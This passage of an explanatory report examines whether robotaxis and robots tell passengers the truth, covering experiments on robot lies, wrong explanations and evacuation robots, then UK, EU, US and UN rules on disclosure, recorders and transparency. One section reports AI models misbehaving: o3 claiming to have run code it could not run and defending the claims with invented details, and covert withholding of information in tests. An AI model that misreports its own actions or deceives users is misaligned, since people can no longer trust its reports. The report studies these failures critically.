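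There were no police. On arrival the game told players so and had them ask the assistant why it had given false information. Each player got one of five replies, chosen at random:

| Reply | Apologises | Admits the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Announces only that the player has arrived | No | No |
| "I am sorry" | Yes | No |
| Is sorry for deceiving the player | Yes | Yes |
| The same in emotional language, asking for forgiveness | Yes | Yes |
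| Explains that it expected reckless driving and lied to slow the player down | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the 20 people who played in person (45%) did not speed. When asked why, they often said that the robot knew more about the situation than they did. About a hundred people online also drove without an assistant, and players with an assistant were 3.5 times as likely to keep to the limit. This comparison measures the effect of the assistant's warning, but it doesn't show that lying works better than honesty, because no group heard a true warning, such as one about the risk of crashing at high speed.

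Players filled in a trust questionnaire before the drive and again after the reply. None of the replies fully restored their trust, but the bare "I am sorry" repaired more of it than the others. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the one that gave a reason repaired the most trust. Rogers and colleagues think the bare apology worked best because people assume false information from a machine is a malfunction unless someone tells them it lied, and the bare apology didn't tell them.

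The players' assumption was sensible, since most people have used faulty devices and few have knowingly used one that lies. But "I am sorry" fits a sensor fault and a lie equally well, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. A company that chose its assistant's wording by picking the reply with the highest trust scores in tests could therefore end up with the bare apology and unintentionally hide the assistant's lies.

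The advantage would probably wear off with repetition. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a proposal for how robots should recover from failures, summarises earlier experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures accumulated. Denial was sometimes less effective than no response. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of people were willing to try again after a robot's first failure, and 63% after its second. These robots failed rather than lied, but someone who mistakes a lie for a failure may well react the same way.

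### The same driving with a wrong explanation

The false police warning changed how people drove. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, kept the driving fixed and changed only the explanation. They showed 232 people simulated videos, 10 to 30 seconds long, of a self-driving car handling situations such as roadworks, erratic drivers and a pedestrian stepping into the road. A voice and a dashboard display explained each action. Every participant saw nine scenes in three versions:

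- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** the car brakes for the pedestrian but names a cyclist.
- **Wrong action and reason:** the car brakes for the pedestrian but announces that it is merging right for a cyclist.

The first three rows below are average ratings from 0 to 10. The last is the share of answers in which people would rather rely on the car than take control.

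| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The drop in confidence surprised the researchers, because the car drove well and identically in all three versions. But the viewers' reaction may have been reasonable, since they couldn't know how the car produced its explanations. If an explanation comes from the car's own state estimate, the word "cyclist" suggests that the software has misidentified a pedestrian, and next time the error might affect the braking. If a separate program writes the sentence, as Waymo's assistant does, the same mistake is almost no evidence about the driving.

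Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a car could show separate indicators for its driving system and its explanation system, so that a muddled explanation doesn't alarm people needlessly. They add that separate indicators would be misleading if the two systems are connected.

Viewers also seem to have considered what would have happened if the car had done what it announced. Wrong announcements that would have led to a crash lowered their confidence by about another 0.45 points.

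The wrong explanations lowered participants' opinion of the car in the experiment, but their general trust in autonomous vehicles was about the same afterward as before. They did feel that they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. The study had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants also saw each scene three times, which may have made the errors easier to notice. The sample was young, with an average age of 23.6.

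### Explanations with no content

Psychologists call an explanation *placebic* when it has the form of a reason but adds no information, true or false. In the classic experiment, which Ellen Langer and colleagues ran in the 1970s, a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the researcher wanted to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason. With the reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, and 94% did when the researcher claimed to be in a rush.

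Eiband and her colleagues then tested empty explanations in a diet app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, planned meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody chose it in the group that got no explanations, but four people did in the group that got real ones, and four did in the group that got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Those last two groups also gave similar trust ratings. With such small groups the result is only a hint, and the team presents it as one. The team also quotes another researcher's worry that a company might use empty explanations "to soothe users", and the reassurances scripted for Waymo's assistant come close to that.

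Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested the same idea in an emergency. Online participants followed a guide robot through a simulated office, and it led them in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting room. Then an alarm went off. A crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. The percentages in the study imply these counts:

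| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (taken from an earlier study) | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

According to the study's abstract, explanations make people more likely to follow "even if these messages are uninformative". The table supports this only weakly, because the rise from 12% to 25% was not statistically significant and most of it came with the polite question alone. Two more people followed when the robot added "because I am a robot".

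The last message worked best and is the more troubling one. It gave people a relevant reason to follow the robot, but the two exits were equally far away, so the robot had no advantage over the crowd. The message persuaded people because it sounded informative about something they couldn't check in time.

Empty reasons can also backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Perhaps people rely less on a bad reason when they already have an opinion, as most do about a song but few passengers do about a radar.

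### The robot in the smoke

People behaved very differently in a real building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues with 42 volunteers. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off the alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through.

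Everyone followed the robot in the emergency, whatever it had done before, although the team had expected people to ignore a robot that had just failed. Only errors during the emergency made people hesitate, and some still followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists less alarming explanations that the researchers also considered. The volunteers may have realised there was no fire, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. The politeness explanation is somewhat plausible, because study participants tend to follow instructions from the study's equipment.

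Everyone followed the unreliable robot in the building, while only 12% followed a silent one in the on-screen simulation. The simulation was less realistic, but it also had a crowd running the other way. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a forecast for passengers. What people say or do at a computer may understate how readily they obey a machine that is physically present.

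### Can passengers tell true reports from false ones?

Telling true from false means believing true reports more often than false ones:

discernment = P(believes | report is true) − P(believes | report is false)

Someone who believes everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does someone who believes nothing. An experiment has to include both true and false reports to measure this. In the hospital game every warning was false, so the 45% who kept to the limit may have been gullible or may have sensibly heeded any warning. To find out which, the researchers could have placed police on half of the routes.

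In Kaufman's study, satisfaction with the explanation halved when the reason was wrong, so people can tell the difference when the pedestrian is in plain view. The evidence is thinner and less encouraging for facts passengers can't see, such as police around the next corner or a blocked sensor. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Federico Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. A misleading explanation also changed people's minds in the online study of the concept display.

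Recent passenger studies mostly measure trust and comfort, not whether passengers can tell true reports from false ones. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave 206 people either a lot of information from a simulated vehicle or a little, and asked about their confidence, comfort and trust. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car agent should speak, has passengers rate whether the vehicle's decisions to speak were useful, disruptive or trustworthy. Such ratings can help designers make a pleasant car. But trust can rise while passengers still can't spot false reports, and a car that lied well would score highly on both comfort and trust.

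False explanations would be hardest to catch for blind and low-vision passengers, some of whom can't check them by looking out the window at all. Those interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) described trusting a driverless car as a kind of faith they already practised every day with human drivers. "We hand over trust to somebody else every day," one said. Their trust had limits, and the study concludes that timely explanations and consistent behaviour matter a great deal to them.

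Another difference between robotaxi passengers and the players in the hospital game is that the players were driving. A false alarm made them slow down, which was safe. In a robotaxi, the dangerous false report is the reassuring one, as with the answers scripted for Waymo's assistant. None of these experiments tested whether a voice saying that all is well would keep people in a car that is in trouble.

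### Would a system lie without being told to?

In all of these experiments, people wrote the false statements or decided that the machine should make them. Language models have also given false accounts of their own actions when nobody asked them to, and evaluators and developers published several examples in 2025.

The research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and published its findings in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model claimed to have run code it had no means of running, in one case on a laptop outside the chat. When users challenged these claims, it often made up more details to defend them.

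*Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes a test that is closer to the case of a car with a dead camera. OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published tests of "covert actions", in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to the people it works for. The o3 model did this in 13% of test runs, and the rate fell to 0.4% after it was trained not to. The researchers cautioned that part of the drop may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

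It is debatable whether these reports were lies. Training that rewards complete and confident answers can produce false reports without anything like a plan to deceive, much as training on human ratings can favour a model that tells raters what they expect to hear. To show that a system lied, an investigator would need evidence, for instance from a probe, that its network contained the correct information, as well as evidence that the false output was not a mistake.

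These results aren't evidence about deployed vehicles. They come from general-purpose language models that worked with text and images, often in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of those models have since been superseded. But the results do give car makers a reason to test for false reports before connecting a language model to a car's voice. Among driving models, the nearest example from 2026 is Alpamayo-1.5, which generated a statement that it would yield to a cyclist and then planned a path that didn't slow down. That looks like a weak link between the model's text and its planned path, and it happened in an edited scene rather than on a road.

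There appears to be no documented case of a vehicle in service deceiving its passengers without someone arranging it. The Cybercab's false announcement of arrival may have been automatic, and in the Cruise case people, not the vehicle, left out the dragging.

### Lying to calm a passenger

If a passenger panics on a motorway and reaches for the door, falsely telling them "We'll be stopping in one minute" might keep them inside until the car can stop. *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (Rogers, 2024), a dissertation by the lead researcher of the hospital game, gives the general argument for such lies. People lie to help one another, and socially competent people know when to do it. Robots that learn from people and are meant to be socially competent may therefore come to lie in the same situations. The false police warning was a lie of this kind, since it discouraged upset drivers from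 speeding.

In a survey reported in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024), people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world if it spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. People who judged a car the same way might excuse a false arrival time but would not accept a false report that all its sensors were working. The distinction is less clear in a car than in the survey, because passengers use the arrival time to decide whether to stay in the car.

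Whether a calming lie helps depends on how likely it is that the passenger's fear is justified. Call that probability *p*. Let *B* be the benefit of calming someone who is in no danger, and *H* the harm of calming someone who is. The lie does more good than harm on average if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*

If the harm is 50 times the benefit, *p* has to be below 1 in 51, or about 2%. Across all rides, *p* is surely far lower than that. But the car would tell this lie only to frightened passengers, and some of them are frightened because they have noticed something wrong, as Elliot Slade was when his Waymo drove through the cones. The car's estimate of *p* comes from its software, which may have missed the hazard in a case like his. The car may therefore fail to detect that it shouldn't lie in the situations where the lie would do the most harm.

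The lie also harms passengers who never panic. Suppose the operator of the monitoring system in the first section replaces half of its alarms with "all normal" to keep people calm. The message then appears in 60 of the 100 faulty rides instead of 20, and in about 9,850 of the 9,900 sound ones. The chance of a fault after "all normal" rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. This makes the message less reliable for every passenger, including those for whom it is true.

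A defender of benevolent deception could reply that the operator should lie very rarely, and only about things that don't affect safety. That would limit the damage to the reports' value as evidence. But passengers can't verify the limit, and the operator who sets it also gains from calm passengers, who make fewer support calls and complaints. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2024) review research on deceptive robots in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*. They see possible benefits but warn of the loss of trust, and recommend more research into when deception helps.

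A false promise is also unlikely to calm a passenger for long. When the minute has passed and the car is still moving, the passenger has a new reason to panic. In the experiments summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI*, a broken promise lowered trust more sharply than simpler responses did.

The operator usually has honest alternatives. If the car really is looking for a place to stop, the voice could say "I'm looking for a safe place to stop. Please keep your seat belt on" and connect the passenger to a person. It could postpone news that isn't urgent. *When2Talk* asks passengers when a vehicle should speak at once, wait or stay silent, and an operator could let its passengers choose before the ride. A passenger who has chosen to hear only about problems that need action has agreed to the silence and knows what it means, as long as the car does report those problems.

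## What laws, standards and recorders let people demand

An operator that lets passengers choose what the car reports can also withdraw that choice. Laws can require a company to disclose facts, but laws on self-driving vehicles mostly require it to inform the government. A passenger who wants the facts about one trip has a better chance of getting them under general data-protection law.

### Information duties in Britain

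The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a chapter on information. The Act regulates two kinds of company, though one robotaxi company could be both. An *authorised self-driving entity* has general responsibility for ensuring that a vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. A *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* detects and deals with problems on journeys where nobody on board has to be ready to drive.

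The government can require these companies to collect and share data routinely. The transport secretary can also send an *information notice*, which requires particular facts by a set date, or an *interview notice*, which requires the company to produce somebody to answer questions. That person must work or have worked for the company but needs no other connection with the United Kingdom, so a notice could name an engineer in California. An information notice can also require data in a different format from the one the company uses, which matters because a log in a proprietary format is of little use to anyone else.

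The Act punishes false and missing information according to how much depends on it:

| Conduct | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an information notice, or giving a materially false or misleading answer to it | 2 years |
| Giving the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or failing to provide safety information it has required | 5 years |
| Destroying, altering or suppressing such information to prevent an accurate answer | 5 years |
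| Committing one of the five-year offences when accurate information would have disclosed a heightened risk, and that kind of incident then kills or seriously injures someone | 14 years |

A company can't go to prison, so the Act extends the offences in the first three rows to individuals. A company may have to nominate a person responsible for its information. If the company commits an offence, that person does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence is also guilty.

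Information counts as relevant to safety if it "would affect a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. This is similar to the first section's test, under which an omission is misleading if the missing item would have changed what a passenger believed.

Under the main British offence of giving false safety information, a company can be convicted without proof that it meant to mislead, unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. American prosecutors charged Cruise with intent to obstruct an investigation after its first written report to the American road-safety regulator left out the dragging. Under the British offence, Cruise would have had to argue that it exercised due diligence even though the paralegal who drafted the report did not know about the dragging.

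"Suppressing" information includes destroying the means of reading it, so it would cover deleting the only key to an encrypted log. But all these offences concern information that was given to the government or should have been. They would not cover Cruise's false statement to reporters or a false message on a passenger's screen.

Passengers could not easily get the information from the government afterwards either. Anyone who obtains it under these powers commits an offence by passing it on without authorisation, although the company's consent is a defence. The government must publish a register of authorised vehicles and a yearly report on how such vehicles perform in general, but neither would help a passenger with questions about a single trip.

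### Inspectors

The Act also creates inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, civil servants with a role like that of Britain's rail and air accident investigators. They can investigate near misses as well as crashes, since an incident qualifies if it could have caused damage. Their job is to find causes and reduce harm, and the Act bars them from determining blame.

British inspectors' powers would have changed both crash investigations described earlier. An inspector can require any person, not just the company, to hand over information or equipment, and can order people not to "access, disturb, move or alter" whatever the inspector specifies. In San Francisco, Cruise had its car back within four hours, whereas an inspector could have ordered the company to leave the car and its computer alone. Inspectors can also enter premises, operate the computers there and seize equipment if copying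 the data would not be enough. They normally need a warrant, unless waiting for one would undermine the investigation.

The inspectors report to the transport secretary, and the Act lets ministers decide by regulation whether to publish the findings. The NTSB published its account of the *Royal Majesty*, so anyone can check its reasoning about the cable and the alarm. An unpublished report could still lead to improvements in later vehicles, but an injured passenger could not read it to learn what went wrong.

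### Does any duty run to the passenger?

The only message to someone on board that the Act provides for is a *transition demand*, a call to take over the driving within a set time. Where the authorisation rules require a vehicle to be able to issue one, everyone who might legally be in charge must be able to perceive it, including people with disabilities. The vehicle must keep driving safely while it waits, signal again when the time runs out, and handle the situation if nobody responds. These rules protect a person in the driving seat, but a robotaxi passenger has no driving to take over and gets no equivalent message.

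Four other provisions come close to a duty towards passengers:

- The holder of a permit for an automated passenger service must publish reports on the service, including how it safeguards passengers.
- A permit holder breaks the rules by leading a reasonable passenger to think that a ride comes under the permit when it could not.
- Businesses may not use certain words to promote vehicles that lack authorisation.
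- If a company's breach of the rules causes road users loss or annoyance, the government can order it to put things right, which may mean paying them.

None of these lets a passenger demand an answer to a question. Ministers could probably create such a right without a new Act, because the list of those with whom companies may have to share data is open-ended. It uses the word "include" before naming public authorities and private businesses such as insurers.

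Passengers may get more help from general consumer law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits British traders from leaving out information that an average customer needs to decide whether to buy. A booking screen that showed the wait for the car but not that the journey would take 70 minutes might break that rule, depending on what else the customer could see before paying. The law is broad enough to cover a misleading route report, but it was not designed to settle whether a sensor was working.

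### What is in force

Most of this is not yet in force. The official text of the Act, updated to 11 June 2026, marks the information offences and the inspectors' powers as prospective. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the remaining provisions should come into force in late 2027.

The permit scheme for passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, except for its civil sanctions, which include the penalty for misleading passengers about a permit. London's first commercial service did not use the scheme. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explains that Uber and the software developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally need a human driver. For now, passengers can therefore ask the driver why the car has stopped.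 When the service began, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

Companies that run pilots without a safety driver already have duties under the special order that allows their vehicles on the road. Their vehicles must record data on how safely they drive. The companies must notify the authorities of safety-relevant occurrences within 24 hours of learning of them and send a fuller report within 30 days. The Department for Transport intends these occurrences to include traffic infractions as well as collisions, which would cover incidents like Elliot Slade's ride through the cones, in which nobody crashed.

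A permit holder also has reason to be accurate. The Department for Transport's consultation response lists, among the proposed grounds for withdrawing a permit, a false statement of fact by the applicant, "whether to the applicant's knowledge or not". This covers honest errors as well as lies, which makes sense if the permit depended on the fact. The ground presumably survived, since a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament's website mentions only one change after the consultation, to allow more data sharing with emergency responders.

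Shoosmiths' *New scheme to fast track AV trials in 2026* expects that permit holders may have to share data on routes, fares, live updates, accidents and complaints. An authority with that data could notice if a fleet regularly took 70 minutes over 10-minute trips and ask why, but passengers would have to rely on the authority to do so.

In Great Britain, it will be an offence to market a vehicle using certain terms unless the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself. Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self driving vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains that the offence had no effect until ministers specified the terms. They have now done so in regulations that take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The terms include "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "automated driving",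 as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* (2026). A second, broader offence covers any promotion likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself, but it had no starting date as of June. Both offences concern what a company claims about a vehicle in general, so a car that can drive itself could give its passengers a false account of their journey without either offence being committed.

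### The UN regulation

Many countries, including Britain, Japan and the EU's members, base their vehicle rules on United Nations regulations, which let one country accept approvals granted by another. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules voted on 24 June 2026 for a regulation on fully driverless systems. Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system and present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Vehicles must also carry a data storage system whose safety-relevant records are available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

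Draft Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. In a legal notice on 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) told the treaty's members that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and that it will enter into force on the day of adoption. The notice contradicts both sources above, which describe the regulation as adopted. UN News also expected it to enter into force in about a month.

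The United States belongs to a separate agreement, under which countries write shared requirements into their own law instead of recognising each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel proposal for those countries, with similar safety requirements and a framework for monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service.

### Rules in the EU and the United States

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. The main US federal rule is the Standing General Order issued by NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. It has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and Cruise violated it. California adds its own vehicle law and permit rules. The table compares what each requires for occupants and for the government, using the version of the federal order that took effect in June 2025.

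| Rule | For the occupants | For the state |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A way to ask the vehicle to stop, and a way to call the remote operator if the safety design relies on one | Evidence of safety before approval, then reports on safety-relevant occurrences |
| NHTSA's order | Nothing | Reports on the most serious crashes within five days, and on lesser ones involving driverless systems monthly |
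| California | A two-way voice link with remote staff if a failure endangers people or stops the vehicle from working as intended | Collision reports from companies testing vehicles within 10 days; passenger safety plans and ride data for the utilities regulator |

California's voice link also sends information about the vehicle's location and status to remote staff, but the passenger learns only what the staff pass on. Another California provision requires manufacturers to tell buyers in writing what information a vehicle's self-driving technology collects. The buyer of a robotaxi is its operator, which is often also the manufacturer.

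NHTSA's order requires companies to report only crashes. It doesn't require a report when a car drives safely for an hour in the wrong direction or falsely tells its passenger that it has arrived. Even for crashes, companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of their written accounts confidential. California has gone a little further. Since July 2026, its police can issue a notice to the company if a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

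### Asking for the data on one trip

If the Austin detour had happened in Vienna, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would entitle the passenger to a copy of the personal data the operator holds about him. He would not have to give a reason, and the first copy would be free. The operator would have to reply within a month, or within three if the request was complex.

How much he received would depend on whether each item counts as information about him:

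| Item | Could he get it? |
|---|---|
| Pickup, destination, times, fare and the path the car took | Almost certainly, since the operator links them to his account |
| Cabin video and recorded calls with support staff | Probably, if the operator still has them, perhaps with other people obscured |
| A log of a sensor fault during the ride | Doubtful, because it describes the car, though he could argue that it concerns his trip |
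| Camera footage of the street | Mostly not, because it shows other people |
| The costs that the route-finding software gave each road | Not as personal data, but perhaps in part through the right to an explanation |

The first row is enough to test a claim such as "this was the fastest route", given a map and traffic data from another source. The third row would contain the report of the car's state that the passenger most needed after a frightening ride, but the law is least certain about that row. British passengers have a similar right under the UK's version of the GDPR, and California's privacy law also gives residents a right to their data. The EU's Data Act gives users access to data from connected products, but the user of a robotaxi is probably the company that runs it.

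The right to an explanation is stronger than it first appears. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result, and the agency invoked trade secrecy.

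The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must therefore be faithful, not merely plausible. The person must also be able to understand it, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual test. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

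The right is hard to apply to a robotaxi's route because it covers only decisions made without human involvement that have a legal effect on somebody or affect them in a similarly significant way. An hour's detour probably doesn't qualify on a free afternoon, but it might on the way to hospital. A decision to charge a particular customer more or to close an account might also qualify. No court appears to have ruled on a vehicle's choice of route.

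The other difficulty is that the company would have to vary the passenger's personal data, such as his pickup point, destination and customer history, and a ban on level crossings isn't part of that data. An operator might therefore answer that any other customer would have received the same route. That answer would be useful for detecting the kind of discrimination that the Athens taxi experiment found, but it would not explain why the car avoided the nearest level crossing. The passenger could reply that the ban is one of the principles actually applied to his request, and he would have a good case, but the court's example does not settle it.

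### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act adds little for the driving itself. Its detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs and giving users clear information, do not apply directly to vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under vehicle-approval law. The Act's right to an explanation covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not driving.

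It is more useful for the voice in the cabin. Since August 2026, companies that supply conversational AI systems have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If the voice Slade heard had been artificial, this would have helped him, since he was unsure what kind of "remote operator or something" had spoken to him. But a voice can correctly identify itself as an AI and still give a false reason for a stop.

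### What a recorder keeps

Rights to information are worth no more than the record behind them. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car on motorways while a human remains ready to take over, and it requires a *data storage system for automated driving*. This device makes an entry whenever one of these things happens:

- somebody switches the system on or off, or overrides it
- the system asks the driver to take over
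- the system begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre* to bring the car to a safe stop
- the system detects a collision, or the car's crash recorder is triggered
- the system or the vehicle suffers a severe failure

Each entry records the type of event, the reason if there is one, the date and the time to the second. The device also stores the software version. It must survive a serious crash, resist tampering and be readable through a standard connection. The lawyers in the Key Largo case would not have had to search for a hacker if the car's data had been readable this way.

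It does not have to store camera images, the objects that the software detected, the path it planned, or the car's speed and position. The Cruise crash shows how much this leaves out. Regulation 157 did not apply to that car, but here is roughly what such a device would have kept:

| Time from impact | What Exponent found in the full logs | Likely entry |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 seconds | The car began to brake and steer away from occupied space | Emergency manoeuvre began |
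| 0 | The car hit a woman, and the software placed the impact on its side | Collision detected |
| +1.83 seconds | The car moved off to look for a place to pull over, dragging her | Minimum-risk manoeuvre began |
| +5.8 seconds | Her effect on a wheel put the car in a degraded state | Possibly, severe failure |

Someone with only the right-hand column would conclude that the car had hit something and was trying to stop safely. The column omits the person, the car's error about where the impact occurred, and the 20 feet of dragging. The collision entry depends on the car detecting the collision, so an undetected collision might leave no entry.

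This is partly because regulators wanted the device to settle whether the human or the system was driving at a given moment, which it does well. Many cars also carry a conventional *event data recorder*, which typically saves the speed, braking and seat-belt status for the last few seconds before a crash. In the United States, federal law makes this data the property of the car's owner or lessee, which in a robotaxi means the company. EU rules keep the data anonymous, so researchers can use it to study crashes but a passenger could not use it to trace a particular car.

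California goes further by requiring a self-driving car to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company to keep that data for three years. An engineer could use the data and the right software version to run a counterfactual test on the drive, which a list of timed events would not allow. But a recording of only those 30 seconds would omit what the Cruise car did after the impact.

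None of these recorders has to keep what the car told its passengers. Large passenger ships, by contrast, must carry a voyage data recorder that stores the radar picture and the voices on the bridge along with position and speed, so investigators can compare what the crew saw with where the ship was. The equivalent for a robotaxi would be a timestamped copy of each on-screen and spoken message. Text takes up almost no space, and without this record, a dispute over a false "all systems normal" message depends on the passenger's memory.

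### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a fuller recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store the machine's sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out what the machine did and why.

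For the Cruise car, such a box would have recorded the intermittent tracking of the woman, the decision to classify the impact as a side collision, and the rejected stopping place. Cruise's own logs must have contained this information, since Exponent was able to reconstruct it. The proposal would therefore have done more to help outsiders rely on the record than to change what the company recorded. For outsiders to rely on it, a regulator would have to require a published format and a custodian other than the company.

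The main objections to continuous recording are privacy and the volume of data. Cameras on a fleet of taxis film everyone on the street, and storing all the footage indefinitely would be expensive and hard to justify. An operator could overwrite the images after a few days unless somebody reports an incident, and keep the planner's decisions for longer. A passenger who first learns weeks later that something was wrong would then find the planner's decisions but not the images.

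The box is also more useful for some designs than others. A person can read what separate modules pass to one another, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres", but not the unnamed numbers inside an end-to-end network. If a driving model also produces a written explanation, the box would preserve it, but the experiments on Alpamayo show that the explanation may have had little to do with the path. In that case, the box should preserve everything needed to run the model again and test it.

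### Levels of transparency

Winfield also led the work on IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. It grades transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses, so a car can score high for investigators but low for passengers.

A robotaxi passenger fits best on the scale for users. Here is that scale with invented examples for the Austin detour, which assume that the other riders' explanation was right:

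| Level | What the user gets | On the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A blue line on a map |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, with simple scenarios | A help page on the roads that the cars avoid |
| 2 | Interactive material for practising with the system | A simulator in the app, where a trip across the railway takes 70 minutes |
| 3 | A brief explanation of what the system has just done, on request | "The car turned south because it may not use the level crossing ahead" |
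| 4 | An answer to what the system would do in a given situation | "If you get out on this side of the railway, the ride will take 9 minutes" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the context | A warning before a visitor books, and silence for a regular who knows the route |

Level 3 is the lowest level that answers the passenger's question during the ride. Level 4 would have been more useful to him if it had been available before he booked, since he could have changed his plans. But a higher level isn't always better, because few people will practise with a simulator before taking a taxi, and constant explanation would irritate most passengers.

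Waymo's cars fall between these levels. The screen has shown short messages explaining why the car has stopped, which is close to level 3. The leaked rules for Waymo's assistant prohibited any comment on what the driving system was doing, which is level 1 at best for questions about the driving.

The standard defines transparency as the transfer of honest information that bears on the causes of the behaviour. Taken seriously, this definition excludes a fluent sentence from a program that has no access to the planner. But pressing the button and hearing an explanation confirms only that the car provides one. An assessor would need to run counterfactual tests on the explanation to find out whether the car deserves level 3.

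### Who can demand what

The table leaves out voluntary standards, since nobody can demand anything under them, and the UN regulation that is still awaiting adoption.

| Who | Which fact | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a vehicle approved under the EU's 2022 rules | Whatever the remote operator can tell, if the vehicle's safety design includes one | The remote operator | During the ride |
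| Passenger in the EU | Whether the voice in the car is an AI | The company that supplies the assistant | When the conversation starts |
| Passenger in the EU or Britain | The record of his or her own trip | The operator | After the ride, normally within a month |
| Passenger in the EU | The principles actually applied in an automated decision | The operator | After the ride, if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect |
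| British authorities | Safety-relevant occurrences in driverless pilots | The pilot's operator | Within 24 hours, with more detail within 30 days |
| British transport secretary | Any fact needed to check safety or compliance | An authorised company or licensed operator | By the date in the notice, once the power is in force (due in late 2027) |
| British incident inspectors | Logs, equipment and answers to questions | Anyone who has them | After a crash or near miss, once the power is in force (due in late 2027) |
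| NHTSA | An account of a crash | The manufacturer or operator | Within five days if serious, otherwise monthly |
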